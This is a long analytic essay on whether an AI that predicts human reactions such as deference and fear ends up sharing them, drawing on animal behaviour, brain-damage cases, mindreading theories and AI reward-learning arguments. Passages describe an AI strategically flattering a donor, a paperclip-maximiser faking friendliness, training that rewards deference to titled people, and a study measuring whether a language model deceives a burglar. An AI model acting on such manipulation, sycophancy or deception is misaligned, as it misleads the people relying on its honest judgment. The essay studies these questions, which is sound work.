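
A cue unrelated to strength can still matter if everyone reacts to it. Suppose two agents are equally strong and the loser of a fight gets −20, so that fighting is worth 5 − 10 = −5 to each. If the custom is that the agent with the larger avatar always presses its claim and the other gives way, the agent with the smaller avatar should yield and get 0, even if it knows that avatar size has nothing to do with strength, because size predicts what its rival will do.

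Maynard Smith and Parker describe what may be such a custom in hamadryas baboons. In an experiment by Hans Kummer, a male who had watched another male pair with a female avoided conflict with him. When the same two males later swapped roles with a different female, the first to arrive again kept her. A difference in strength can't explain both results. Such a custom can also fail, as it did in swallowtail butterflies. Normally, a male arriving at an occupied hilltop retreats. But when an experimenter let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and then released both on the same day, they had a long and damaging fight.

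An AI system can also use people's deference without sharing it. If it is negotiating with a vain donor, it may use his full title and praise his judgment because he would otherwise walk out. This strategic deference is compatible with an accurate view of his proposal. The system might also plan around other people's deference, for instance by having a professor sign a letter that a junior colleague could have signed just as well. Neither is a leak, but it would be a leak if the donor's title also raised the system's estimate of his proposal's quality.

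Maynard Smith and Parker's analysis of bluffing shows why it helps to keep representing a bias separate from acting on it. They imagine an animal with a mane that makes it look larger than it is. An "optimistic" bluffer behaves as if it were that large, and so gets into fights it may lose. A "pessimistic" bluffer benefits when rivals retreat from its mane, but decides whether to fight according to its real size. In their model, the pessimistic bluffer can always spread through a population of non-bluffers when the harm from injury outweighs the value of the prize, while the optimistic one can do so only under some conditions.

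A language model can defer without being this shrewd. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating models information about the other side's preferences. The models represented those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

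### Whether a strategy can become a disposition

A system that repeatedly defers for strategic reasons might come to defer when there is no reason to, because training rewards behaviour regardless of the reasoning behind it. Suppose that agreeing with people who have grand titles earns a high score in every training task. A system that works out each time whether agreeing will raise its score gets the same reward as one that has simply learned to agree with people who have such titles, and the second approach may be easier to learn. Outside those tasks, the second system would still agree with people who have grand titles, a bias inherited from a strategy that worked in training.

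The Chicken experiments give some support to this view. Rachum and colleagues moved trained agents into groups of untrained ones. At first, a trained agent would yield to a newcomer that had never beaten it, because the newcomer had the same number as one of its old superiors. With two trained agents and four newcomers, the newcomers typically reproduced 80 percent of the old rank relations among themselves, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The trained agents' habits thus taught the newcomers the old order, after which yielding to the same numbers benefited the trained agents again.

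There are also good reasons to doubt that repetition is enough. Most of these agents yielded to some opponents and escalated against others, so yielding hadn't made them submissive in general. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents kept a rank for a while and then changed it, which suggests that further experience can undo the habit. And if a system's weights stay fixed while people use it, writing many flattering letters to donors won't change them. The danger is greatest in training where the cue and the reward always occur together. Including tasks in which the titled person is wrong, and agreeing with them lowers the score, would give the system an incentive to distinguish having a title from being right.

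### Telling inference, strategy and bias apart

All three can produce the same act of yielding, so telling them apart requires changing the situation and checking whether the system still yields. In the table, the system has a 30 percent chance of winning a fight, losing has a payoff of -10, and the prize is initially worth 10.

| Change to the situation | Sound inference | Strategic deference | Bias |
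|---|---|---|---|
| The cue has no bearing on the outcome or on what others will do | Cue has no effect | Continues if an audience expects deference | Cue still has an effect |
| Nobody will learn what the system chose | Continues if the odds are the same | Stops if it was for an audience | Continues |
| The prize rises from 10 to 30 | Fights, because 9 − 7 = 2 | Stops if the prize is worth more than the audience's goodwill | May continue |

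The last row needs care because a biased system can still respond to stakes. With a true chance of winning of 30 percent, fighting becomes worthwhile once the prize exceeds about 23. If a rival's loud voice makes the system act as though its chance were 20 percent, it won't fight until the prize exceeds 40. A tester can check for this bias by raising the prize in steps against a loud rival and a quiet rival of equal strength. If the system needs a larger prize before it will challenge the loud rival, the difference measures the bias. The test of unobserved choices has a different weakness, since it works only if the system believes nobody is watching.

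A system may also yield because it has a false belief. If it has learned from human writing that loud people usually win fights, it will give loudness too much weight even if its reasoning is otherwise sound. Good evidence that loudness doesn't predict who wins should then correct both its forecasts and its own choices. If its forecasts improve but it still yields to loud rivals, the false belief can't be the whole explanation.

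## Understanding a reaction and having it in human beings

People can correct a belief and still keep the reaction that went with it. Someone who learns that loud men win no more fights than quiet ones may still shrink from loud men. Less often, a person knows what frightens others but feels almost no fear. If nobody could understand a reaction without having it, an AI system that accurately predicted a panel's vote would have to share the panel's bias. Human cases can show whether understanding a reaction always comes with having it, at least in people.

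### A woman who felt almost no fear

The amygdala is a small structure deep in each half of the brain. A rare disease damaged both amygdalae in a woman researchers call S.M. but left her with normal intelligence, memory and language. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her when she was 44 (*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, 2011).

Researchers first took S.M. to an exotic pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. Yet she held one for over three minutes and asked 15 times to touch a larger one, although an employee kept warning her that the big snakes could bite. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house, she led a group of five strangers and laughed at the hidden actors while the others screamed. Ten frightening film clips had little or no effect on her, though she responded normally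 to clips meant to amuse or disgust her. Over three months, she also recorded how she felt when a handheld device prompted her at random moments. Her average fear score across 156 answers was zero, but she reported every other basic emotion.

Attackers had also held S.M. up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and a woman twice her size had once accosted her. She remembered being upset and angry, but not afraid.

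S.M. remarked that most people would probably find the film clips scary. She correctly predicted a reaction she didn't have, and Feinstein and colleagues take this as evidence that a failure to understand the concept of fear can't fully explain her lack of it. However, this was only one remark, and they didn't test how well she could predict other people's fear across many situations.

S.M.'s understanding also had gaps, as she was very bad at recognising fear in faces and noticing threats around her. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that patients with damage to both amygdalas rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do. Losing a reaction can therefore change a person's judgments too. The review also notes that people whose amygdala damage comes later in life recognise fearful faces normally, whereas S.M.'s damage came very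 early. One proposed explanation is that people need the amygdala to learn about fear but not to remember what they have learned. If so, a person might need to have a reaction while learning about it, but be able to lose the reaction later and keep the knowledge.

S.M. is a single case, and the researchers took no bodily measurements during the outings. Not all patients with amygdala damage resemble her. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* describes one who expresses a normal range of emotion. Such damage also doesn't remove every form of fear. In a later experiment described in *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury*, three patients with damage to both amygdalas inhaled carbon dioxide, and all had panic attacks. The damage may therefore block fear of things seen and heard while sparing fear that starts inside the body. A person, or any other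 system, that doesn't react to one kind of trigger may still have the same reaction to another.

Losing her fear didn't make S.M. a better judge of danger. An agent that compared the values of fighting and retreating could retreat without fear, but S.M. kept reaching for animals she had just heard were unsafe. Feinstein and colleagues link her lack of fear to her history of repeatedly returning to dangerous situations. Knowing about a danger protects someone only if it affects what they do, and in people that effect seems to depend largely on fear.

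### Social knowledge that doesn't guide conduct

A patient known as E.V.R. had a successful career and a happy marriage before surgeons removed a tumour from his frontal lobes. The damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of those lobes. Afterwards he divorced twice and went bankrupt through predictably bad business ventures. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested him on questions about hypothetical social situations and found that his social knowledge was intact, so he could describe sensible conduct even though he didn't follow it in his own life.

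Greene and Haidt (2002) describe the same combination in other patients with ventromedial damage, who keep their abstract social knowledge but show disastrous judgment in real life. In a gambling task where some packs of cards lose money over time, healthy people usually begin to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad pack. The patients don't show this warning response, and they keep drawing from the bad packs. Damasio proposes that past rewards and punishments leave bodily feelings that normally steer people's choices, and that the damage stops these feelings from returning when a similar choice comes up.

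The worry about the prize is that information about the panel might improperly affect an award. E.V.R. had the opposite problem, because relevant knowledge failed to affect his decisions when it should have. His case shows that a person can answer questions about social life well and still behave very differently. But it is a single case, and hypothetical questions lack the time pressure and temptations of real life.

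Other patients with ventromedial damage may have lost some understanding as well. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 of them with 9 patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Some of their bad decisions might therefore come from misreading people rather than failing to use what they know.

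### Empathy on request

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and antisocial behaviour. In most people, seeing someone get hurt activates some of the brain areas that respond to their own pain, which researchers call a vicarious response. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues tested whether people with psychopathy lack this response or just don't produce it unprompted.

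TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes a study in which researchers scanned 18 people with psychopathy and a control group. Participants first watched short clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way, with instructions to watch as they would a favourite film. In another part of the experiment, they had to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling. They also experienced the same kinds of touch themselves, so the researchers could compare their responses to seeing touch and feeling it.

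People with psychopathy showed weaker vicarious responses than the controls when they only watched, but the difference shrank when they were instructed to imagine the other person's feelings. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes their responses to painful clips under this instruction as similar to the controls', while *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* reports only a smaller difference. In both papers, the instruction strengthened or brought out a response that had been weak or absent without it.

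Most earlier experiments could not have detected this. As *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out, they recorded people's responses to pictures or sounds without asking them to do anything, so a weak response might have reflected inattention or lack of motivation rather than inability. A more recent study, *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, also used passive viewing and has the same limitation. It found that brain areas involved in movement and touch responded less to other people's expressions in 19 offenders with strong psychopathic traits than in 19 healthy men.

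Meffert's result is only suggestive. The sample was small, and a brain response in a pain-related area doesn't prove that the person feels anything, let alone that they would help. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative for this reason. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013) also found contrary evidence. Even when told to imagine another person in pain, participants with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and the insula, both involved in emotion.

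Psychopathy also affects understanding, as well as feeling. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists both reduced fear and difficulty recognising fear from faces, bodies and voices, much as in people with amygdala damage.

If asking people to imagine someone's feelings can strengthen their own reaction, the wording of a test can affect its result. A person who showed no sign of being impressed by the tall speaker might become impressed when asked to imagine being on the panel. Testing people only after such a request would then overstate their usual reaction, while never making the request would miss a reaction they were capable of.

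### Reacting against one's own belief

People can also have a reaction that conflicts with what they believe. The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway extending 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim. Visitors know that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, yet some cling to the sides. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, named the state behind this behaviour "alief". An alief is a cluster of associations that become active together, typically made up of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk, these are the sight of a drop, fear and an urge to get off, and they persist even though the visitor believes the glass is safe.

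Gendler argues that this isn't doubt, since visitors who reach the other side don't feel that they have survived a gamble. They also haven't forgotten that the glass is solid. Self-deception doesn't fit either, because they readily say that the walkway is safe.

Some of her best examples come from the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one experiment, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which one to label "sugar" and which "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat from the bottle with the cyanide label. In a follow-up, the second label had the words "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and a skull and crossbones with "not" in front of it. People were still reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from that bottle, though somewhat less than in the first experiment. They knew the label was true, but the mention of poison still produced some of the reaction.

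A prize panel could have similar trouble with a grand title. Telling its members that the title is irrelevant might correct their beliefs without reducing their deference. Reminding them to ignore it would also mention it again. These are extrapolations, since Rozin's experiments concern contamination and harm rather than rank.

An alief also doesn't always cause the movement it prepares. Many frightened visitors still walk to the middle of the Skywalk. Gendler cites William James's stronger principle that every mental representation of a movement tends to start that movement unless an opposing representation prevents it. If James is right, even thinking about yielding makes a person slightly more likely to yield.

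Alief may not be a single state. Gendler considers the objection that it's just a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act under one name, and replies that such clusters may be more basic than the separate attitudes people later develop. The case of S.M. gives the objection some support. She could see and name a snake without feeling fear or pulling back, so the parts can occur separately in an adult brain, whatever their origin.

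### Two accounts of how people read minds

These cases show that understanding a reaction and having it can occur separately, but they don't explain why the two so often occur together. One reason may be how people work out what others think and feel, which psychologists call mindreading. There are two main accounts of it.

According to theory-theory, people use a mostly unspoken theory of how minds work, including generalisations such as "panels tend to favour confident speakers". A person could apply this one to the prize without liking confident speakers. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* explains that I feed another person's beliefs and goals into my own decision-making process and attribute the resulting simulated decision to them. To predict the panel's choice, I would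 imagine being a member, notice which speaker I was inclined to favour, and expect the panel to favour him too.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, a leading defender of simulation theory, accepts that people also use theory, for example to decide what to imagine. De Vignemont and Mercier (2013), in *Under influence*, divide his version of simulation into four steps:

1. Select the relevant information about the other person and their situation.
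2. Run one's own emotional, reasoning or decision-making processes on it "offline", without acting on the result.
3. Obtain an output, such as an emotion, belief or intention.
4. Attribute that output to the other person.

A leak could begin at the third step. Unlike a generalisation about panels, which is a fact about other people, the output of a simulation is a state of the person doing the simulating, who has to keep track that it stands for someone else's state.

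Researchers disagree about how much mindreading depends on reproducing another person's mental state. Some patients with amygdala damage, including S.M., seem impaired both at feeling fear and at recognising it in others, as one would expect if people recognised fear by producing a little of it themselves. But *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that about half of the patients described with such damage recognise fear normally.

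Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, accepts that something like simulation may help people understand simple actions and some basic emotions. But she argues that an intuitive theory of the mind better explains the mistakes people make about thoughts, beliefs and decisions. If I predict your decision by running the same kind of process you use, any quirk in that process should appear in my prediction automatically. Yet the Yale students who forecast the results of Milgram's experiment badly underestimated obedience, an error that a wrong theory of obedience would easily explain.

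Simulation theorists can reply that the students ran the right process on poor information. Reading about a stern experimenter doesn't put anyone under the pressure of standing in front of him. This reply is plausible, but it makes simulation theory harder to test, because a defender can attribute almost any error to what the person failed to imagine. Saxe returned to the debate when she reviewed Goldman's book, and she summed up her verdict on the brain research in the review's title, *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is* (2009).

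The reaction to an imposing agent combines a feeling with beliefs about what will happen, so people may both simulate the panel's awe and use a theory to work out how awe affects votes.

### Quarantine and its failures

If people simulate others, they need what Goldman calls quarantine. They have to keep their own beliefs and desires out of the simulation when the other person doesn't share them, and keep the simulated states out of their own decisions.

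People often let their own knowledge distort their predictions of what others will think or do. In a classic test, children see a puppet called Maxi put chocolate in a cupboard and leave, and his mother then moves it to the fridge. Children under four typically say Maxi will look in the fridge, where they know the chocolate is. Adults make subtler versions of this mistake. De Vignemont and Mercier cite business experts who fail to set aside what they know when predicting the forecasts of less informed people. They also note that simulation isn't the only possible explanation, because people may instead be assuming that others think as they do, which is often a sensible rule of thumb.

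This kind of failure complicates any test for a leak. A judge who is impressed by tall speakers may project that taste onto the panel and predict that it will be impressed too. The judge's forecast and decision would then show the same bias, but the judge's taste would have shaped the forecast, rather than the forecast shaping the decision. The test in the grant example avoids this confusion by changing only the forecast.

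De Vignemont and Mercier describe two ways another person's state can influence one's own decisions. A simulated state may lose the mental "tag" that marks it as someone else's, as when a person catches a companion's anxiety without realising where it came from. Or the tag may stay in place, but the simulated state guides the person's action anyway. They compare the second case to a soldier who follows his officer's judgment and attacks at night, though he thinks it a bad idea. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because obedience is more or less voluntary.

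The best-known evidence comes from Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2010), in *Seeing it their way*. Participants saw a picture of a room with up to three red discs on its walls and a human avatar facing one wall. They had to confirm how many discs they themselves could see. On some trials the avatar faced all the discs, and on others some were behind it. Each of the three experiments had 16 participants.

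When participants switched between judging their own view and the avatar's, they took 48 milliseconds longer to confirm their own count if the avatar saw fewer discs. When the two tasks were in separate blocks, the delay was 37 milliseconds. In the third experiment, participants judged only their own view, and the delay fell to 21 milliseconds, about 4 percent of response time. Replacing the avatar with a rectangle caused no significant delay. Samson and colleagues concluded that people work out what others can see even when it is irrelevant to their task.

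Other researchers think that the avatar merely draws attention to the wall it faces, as an arrow might. Samson and colleagues had suggested that the interference might disappear if participants thought the avatar couldn't see, but in a later experiment the effect appeared even though the avatar could not see the same things as the participant. That result counts against the idea that people were computing the avatar's view. Even on the original interpretation, the effect may be limited to simple facts. The title of a follow-up by Surtees, Samson and Apperly (2016) states that limit: *Unintentional perspective-taking calculates whether something is seen, but not how it is seen*. A colleague's admiration for a title is much more complicated than whether a disc is in view.

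The disc experiments also mainly measure speed. In the third, the avatar's view had no significant effect on how many mistakes people made. A bias in awarding a prize would have to change the answer rather than only delay it.

Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, tested whether another person's false belief changes the answer a participant gives. The participant and a second person watched an experimenter bury a ball in a long trough of sand. The experimenter then moved the ball, sometimes while the second person was out of the room. The participant always saw the move and then marked where the ball was. If other people's beliefs leak into one's own actions, the mark should shift towards the old place when the second person wrongly thinks the ball is still there.

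In the first experiment, with 34 participants, the mark shifted by 1.1 centimetres in one condition. It didn't shift in a second condition, in which participants first had to consider the other person's physical viewpoint, although the researchers had expected this to strengthen the effect. A second experiment with 34 new participants found a shift of about 1 centimetre. Samuel and colleagues then ran a stricter test with 64 people. Participants knew that the ball had moved but not where, so they had no definite knowledge that could keep the other person's belief from influencing their guesses. Their guesses were no closer to the old place when the other person believed the ball was there. The data were about three and a half times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, short of the factor of six that the researchers had set as their standard.

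On balance, these results favour the view that adults usually keep other people's false beliefs separate from their own, though those beliefs may still have a small influence. The results also fit an evolutionary argument in *Under influence*. Someone who absorbed the beliefs of everyone nearby would be easy to mislead, so natural selection should have favoured safeguards, or a way of working out what others think that depended less on keeping their beliefs separate.

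Avoiding simulation might not remove the risk entirely. Samuel and colleagues describe another possible route, in which a person correctly attributes a belief to someone else and uses it to predict what that other person will do. The predicted action then competes with the predictor's own plan. On this account, a prediction could affect the predictor's behaviour even if they had used a theory and never imagined holding the other person's belief. There was no sign of this in the strict test either.

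### From people to other systems

S.M.'s remark about the films shows that a person can predict a reaction without having it at that moment. Understanding a reaction therefore doesn't always require having it, at least in humans and for fear of things outside the body. The remark doesn't show that someone who had never had the reaction could learn to understand it, and the evidence on early amygdala damage gives some reason to doubt that they could learn to understand it fully.

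If people predict others' reactions by simulating them, a human bias could plausibly affect the forecaster's own decisions, because the forecaster has to produce the inclination before attributing it to somebody else. It is much less clear how often this happens. The experiments on discs and buried balls found small, disputed or absent effects, and neither set involved rank, size or threats. We can't infer from them how much imagining a panel's admiration for a tall speaker would sway a person's own vote.

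An AI system may not face the same problem. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an AI need not use its own mind to simulate people, and a system that predicted panels from statistics alone would have no simulated admiration to keep out of its decisions. Another system might use much of the same internal processing to predict a choice and to make one, which would give it the same problem. We can't learn which description fits a particular AI system by studying human brains, because they evolved under pressures that training doesn't reproduce. In particular, training won't produce a safeguard against other people's biases unless something in it rewards keeping them out of the system's own choices.

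## Whether a shared concept brings a shared motive

A rider can know that her horse will shy at plastic bags without being alarmed by them herself. Similarly, an AI system might predict that a panel will favour a tall speaker without favouring tall speakers itself. Or the concepts it uses to understand the panel's reaction might also influence its own decisions, giving it some of the same bias. Philosophers and AI researchers have defended both possibilities, mostly with arguments rather than experiments.

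### The case for separation

The argument that a system can predict a reaction without sharing it has three premises:

1. A forecast of someone's reaction is a fact about the world, much like a weather forecast.
2. Facts alone don't select actions. An agent also needs a goal, a preference or a value function.
3. A capable system can model a mind without putting itself into the state it is modelling.

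If all three are true, predicting a reaction accurately doesn't by itself make the predictor share it. How someone uses the prediction depends on what they are trying to achieve. Knowing that the panel will pick the tall speaker might lead a gambler to bet on him and a rival to wear thicker soles to look taller, but it gives someone judging the work on merit no reason to do anything.

*Sympathetic Minds* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that a system can model a mind from the outside. Yudkowsky uses "empathy" to mean predicting other people by simulating them with one's own brain. "Sympathy" also involves reinforcement. When a person smiles because a friend smiles, or hurts because a friend hurts, the friend's pleasure or pain acts as a reward or punishment for the observer. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution could easily add sympathy to empathy, because the machinery for mirroring others already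 existed and a creature that winced when its relatives and allies winced would help them in many situations.

Unlike the brain, which can't switch its visual areas to hearing when the lights go out, a computer program can reassign its computing power at once. It could run a separate model of the person it is predicting, perhaps using different algorithms, and keep that model's data apart from its own state. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips but which still needs human cooperation. It models how people react, does whatever will make them well disposed towards it, and may even display a smile. Feeling what they feel would not help it make paperclips. Such a system could predict a clerk's awe of a general perfectly, but in its own decisions it would weigh the general only by his power over the paperclip supply.

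This example shows that separation is possible, but not that training will produce it. The paperclip maker is an expected utility maximiser, a system that predicts the likely results of each action and takes the one that best serves its goal. Yudkowsky himself notes that happiness belongs to reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape an agent's behaviour, rather than to expected utility maximisers. Today's AI systems get many of their tendencies from training, so the paperclip maker is little guide to what they will learn to value. In a language model, a forecast can also be more than a fact, since the model's prediction of what a person would write can become its own answer.

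### Whether a fact can move anyone to act

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On the modern Humean view, a motive needs both a belief and a desire. Someone who believes a bridge is about to collapse will turn back if she wants to stay alive, while a news photographer with the same belief may move closer.

Critics reply that some beliefs seem to motivate people by themselves. A woman who concludes that she ought to visit a sick friend appears to need no further motive. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that she may well have a desire to visit, but that the desire can result from her seeing a reason to go, rather than being one she already had. Humeans answer that she must already have wanted to be a good friend or to do what was right. The dispute is hard to settle because a Humean can suppose a desire behind almost any action.

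The argument for separation doesn't depend on whether the critics are right. Their best examples are beliefs about what one ought to do or has reason to do, and "this panel favours tall speakers" is not such a belief. That belief would give a judge a reason to favour the tall speaker only if the judge also believed the panel's taste was a good guide to merit, which would be an ordinary mistake about evidence.

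A bigger difficulty is that Hume separates beliefs from desires, but they may not be separate in a trained system. The same internal features can help the system both predict an outcome and judge how good it would be.

### How value could spread

Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that shared features will lead to shared motives by default, though he calls the argument pretty speculative. The argument applies to any agent that has a rich world model and learns from experience which situations are rewarding, including mammals, birds and possibly future AI systems.

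Such an agent can't experience the reward for every situation, so it has to estimate most rewards from similar situations it has met. How similar two situations look depends on how the world model describes them. An efficient world model uses one concept of pain, whoever is in pain. Millidge points out that separate concepts for oneself and for others would at least double the storage and data the agent needs. The internal codes for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" will therefore be similar. If the value function gives similar values to similar codes, it will treat her pain as somewhat bad, even if the agent's actual rewards are entirely selfish.

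Millidge calls this a misgeneralisation, since the agent applies what it learned about itself to a case where it doesn't hold. He thinks something similar happens in a separate brain system that predicts bodily reactions such as flinching or fleeing. The concept of someone else in pain has many of the features that usually come before the agent's own pain, so the system prepares the body accordingly.

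He agrees with Yudkowsky about pure utility maximisers. A system that could look up the value of any situation directly would have nothing to misgeneralise, and could simulate a person's mind in detail while giving no weight to their distress. His own argument concerns systems that learn their values from limited experience, which could share human reactions that Yudkowsky's paperclip maker would lack.

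If Millidge is right, agents should feel more for those they represent as similar to themselves. He cites evidence that people empathise more with members of their own group, and less with species more distantly related to us. He also cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. In a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, participants' brains first responded to the suffering of both groups, then suppressed the response to the other side. One would expect that order if sympathy spreads automatically and people then learn to restrict it.

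The same findings fit the view that animals evolved sympathy because it helped them survive and reproduce. It is hard to choose between the two explanations using animal behaviour, because every animal has both a learning brain and a long evolutionary history. A better test would use artificial agents with purely selfish rewards and no human data, but neither Millidge nor his main critic reports one.

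### Tofu, feta and cookies

That critic is Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI systems might acquire motives. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he points out that tofu and feta have a lot in common, since both are pale foods that one can pick up with a fork. By Millidge's reasoning, a person who likes tofu should also like feta a little. Yet adults form separate opinions of the two because the foods taste different and people learn from tasting them.

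Byrnes applies the same reasoning to eating tofu and watching a friend, Ahmed, eat it. A world model has to distinguish these cases to predict anything useful. When I eat the tofu, I taste it, need to chew and end up full, but when Ahmed eats it, I taste nothing and stay hungry. The value function can use the same differences. Each time Ahmed eats and I get nothing from it, my brain receives a signal that its estimate was too high, and learns to value the two events differently.

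He accepts that value can spread briefly. A child who loves tofu may look kindly on feta the first time she sees it, until she takes a bite or someone tells her it isn't tofu. He also accepts that the overlap in meaning is permanent, since thinking about my tofu and about Ahmed's will always involve the concept of tofu. But he denies that the overlap in motive will last once feedback arrives.

In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes adds that a sensible learner extends a value to a new case only when the reason for it also applies there. Someone who enjoys the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu has good reason to expect the same pleasure from feta, but someone who picks up tofu only for its taste does not.

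Byrnes gives a numerical example of this argument. Suppose a learner values its own next cookie at 10 and, because of the overlap, values the sight of Joe about to eat a cookie at 2. The 2 could arise if the learner's own cookie activates ten internal features, each adding 1 to the value, and Joe's cookie activates two of those ten.

Joe now eats his cookie, and the learner receives a reward R. A standard learning rule moves the old value V part of the way towards that reward:

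V ← V + α(R − V).

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the value toward the reward R. Joe's cookie gives the learner nothing, so R = 0. With α = 0.5, the first update gives 2 + 0.5 × (0 − 2) = 1, and each later cookie halves the value again. But suppose Joe always breaks off a piece for the learner, worth a reward of 1.

| Cookies Joe has eaten | Value if the learner gets nothing (R = 0) | Value if the learner gets a piece (R = 1) |
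|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| Eventually | 0 | 1 |

If the learner gets nothing, the motive disappears. If it gets a piece, the value settles at 1 and stays there because the learning rule has no error left to correct. Spillover therefore persists to the extent that something rewards it.

The ten features also show how a concept can stay shared after the motive has gone. The two shared features can keep adding 2 to the value of Joe's cookie if training makes the features specific to Joe subtract 2. The total is then zero, although the concepts overlap as much as before. But when a stranger called Ann picks up a cookie, the shared features add 2 again, and nothing cancels it unless the learner has attached the correction to a broader feature, such as "someone other than me". A system may therefore have unlearned a spillover in every case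 it trained on and still show it in a new one.

Millidge largely accepts the point about feedback. In the comments on his essay, he agrees that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, and he presents the effect as a starting signal that developers could strengthen. The remaining dispute is over how quickly feedback removes the spillover and why so much sympathy survives in adult humans. Byrnes thinks evolution must have added something to preserve it.

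### From cookies to imposing agents

"People fear him" and "he is a danger to me" share the concepts of a particular man, fear and harm. Millidge's reasoning implies that a system that has learned to avoid dangers to itself should also become somewhat wary of anyone other people fear. That wariness would be a leak in a task where other people's fear was irrelevant. Byrnes's reasoning implies that the wariness should fade if the man keeps turning out to be harmless and the training signal reflects the mistake.

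An AI system may start with less overlap than a human would. One commenter on Millidge's essay notes that an AI shares none of our physiology and may have no experience that corresponds to human pain. Millidge also gives the AI's very different body, perhaps spread across data centres, as a reason to expect a weaker effect. But he expects training on human text to give the AI a detailed understanding of human experience, which could bring the concepts closer together.

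But fear is harder to unlearn than an interest in other people's cookies, because other people's fear is often good evidence of danger, while watching Joe eat never fills the learner's stomach. Suppose a man whom others fear does the system harm worth −10 in three out of ten encounters and no harm in the other seven. A value function based only on other people's fear will settle near −3. That is a reasonable estimate if the system has no other information. It becomes a bias if the system has information showing that the man can't affect the result, as in a contest judged on written work, and still marks him down or gives way to him.

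Yielding can also prevent the experience that would correct it. In the earlier contest, an agent with a 70 percent chance of winning should fight, because fighting is worth 4 and yielding 0. Suppose that seeing others retreat from its loud rival has lowered the agent's estimate of fighting from 4 to −2. It will yield every time and receive 0, as it expected, so it never learns what fighting would have brought and its estimate stays at −2. The cookie learner doesn't have this problem because it sees the result of Joe's cookie whatever it does. The agent can correct its estimate only if it sometimes fights anyway, or if training shows it what would have happened.

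Even when feedback arrives, it may be too rare or too weak to matter. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.5, it takes 69 cookies rather than one to halve the value. A mistake that does almost no harm also creates little pressure to correct it. Byrnes gives the example of a person who tenses their stomach at a flash in the corner of the eye. Even if a real blow follows only 2 percent of the time, tensing is worthwhile as long as the blow would be more than 50 times as bad as the effort of tensing. A brain that strongly unlearned the reaction after each false alarm would leave the person exposed, so he presumes that brains update only weakly on such errors. This explanation fits threat reactions particularly well, and he says he still cringes a little, as an adult, when he sees someone else get punched.

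An AI system won't necessarily have the same asymmetry, though its developers could create one. If training penalized a single insult to an important person far more than a hundred needless concessions, the system would do better to concede whenever it was in doubt.

Training can also reward the mistake directly, as in the case where Joe shares his cookie. If the people who rate a system's answers prefer deferential ones, a value function that assigns higher value to deference predicts the reward correctly, and more training of the same kind will only make its estimate more accurate.

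The last possibility is that something protects the spillover from correction. Byrnes discusses how brains might do this in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), but stresses that his examples are partly exercises. Baby geese learn to follow a large object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, usually their mother but sometimes a boot. He suggests that after those hours, the part of the brain that recognises "mother" stops receiving error signals. In the learning rule, this amounts to setting α to zero, which fixes the value at its current level.

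In his account of young children's fear of strangers, the child, unlike the goose, keeps learning after the first impression. An unfamiliar adult nearby sets off fear by default, and the child's brain learns to expect that fear. If the stranger stays, plays and does nothing bad, the brain learns the opposite, and the child is relaxed at the next meeting.

A language model whose weights stay fixed after release is more like the goose, because any spillover from training will recur in every new conversation.

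### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

The AI company AE Studio has tried to create the overlap on purpose through self-other overlap fine-tuning, which trains a model to process statements about itself and about others more similarly. The idea comes from research linking empathy in people to overlap between their brain responses to themselves and to others. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) tested whether the method would make a language model less deceptive.

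In their main scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room contains something cheap, such as a plastic fork, and another contains something expensive, such as an espresso machine. Both the model and Bob want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks where it is. If the model points him to the room with the cheap object, its answer counts as deceptive.

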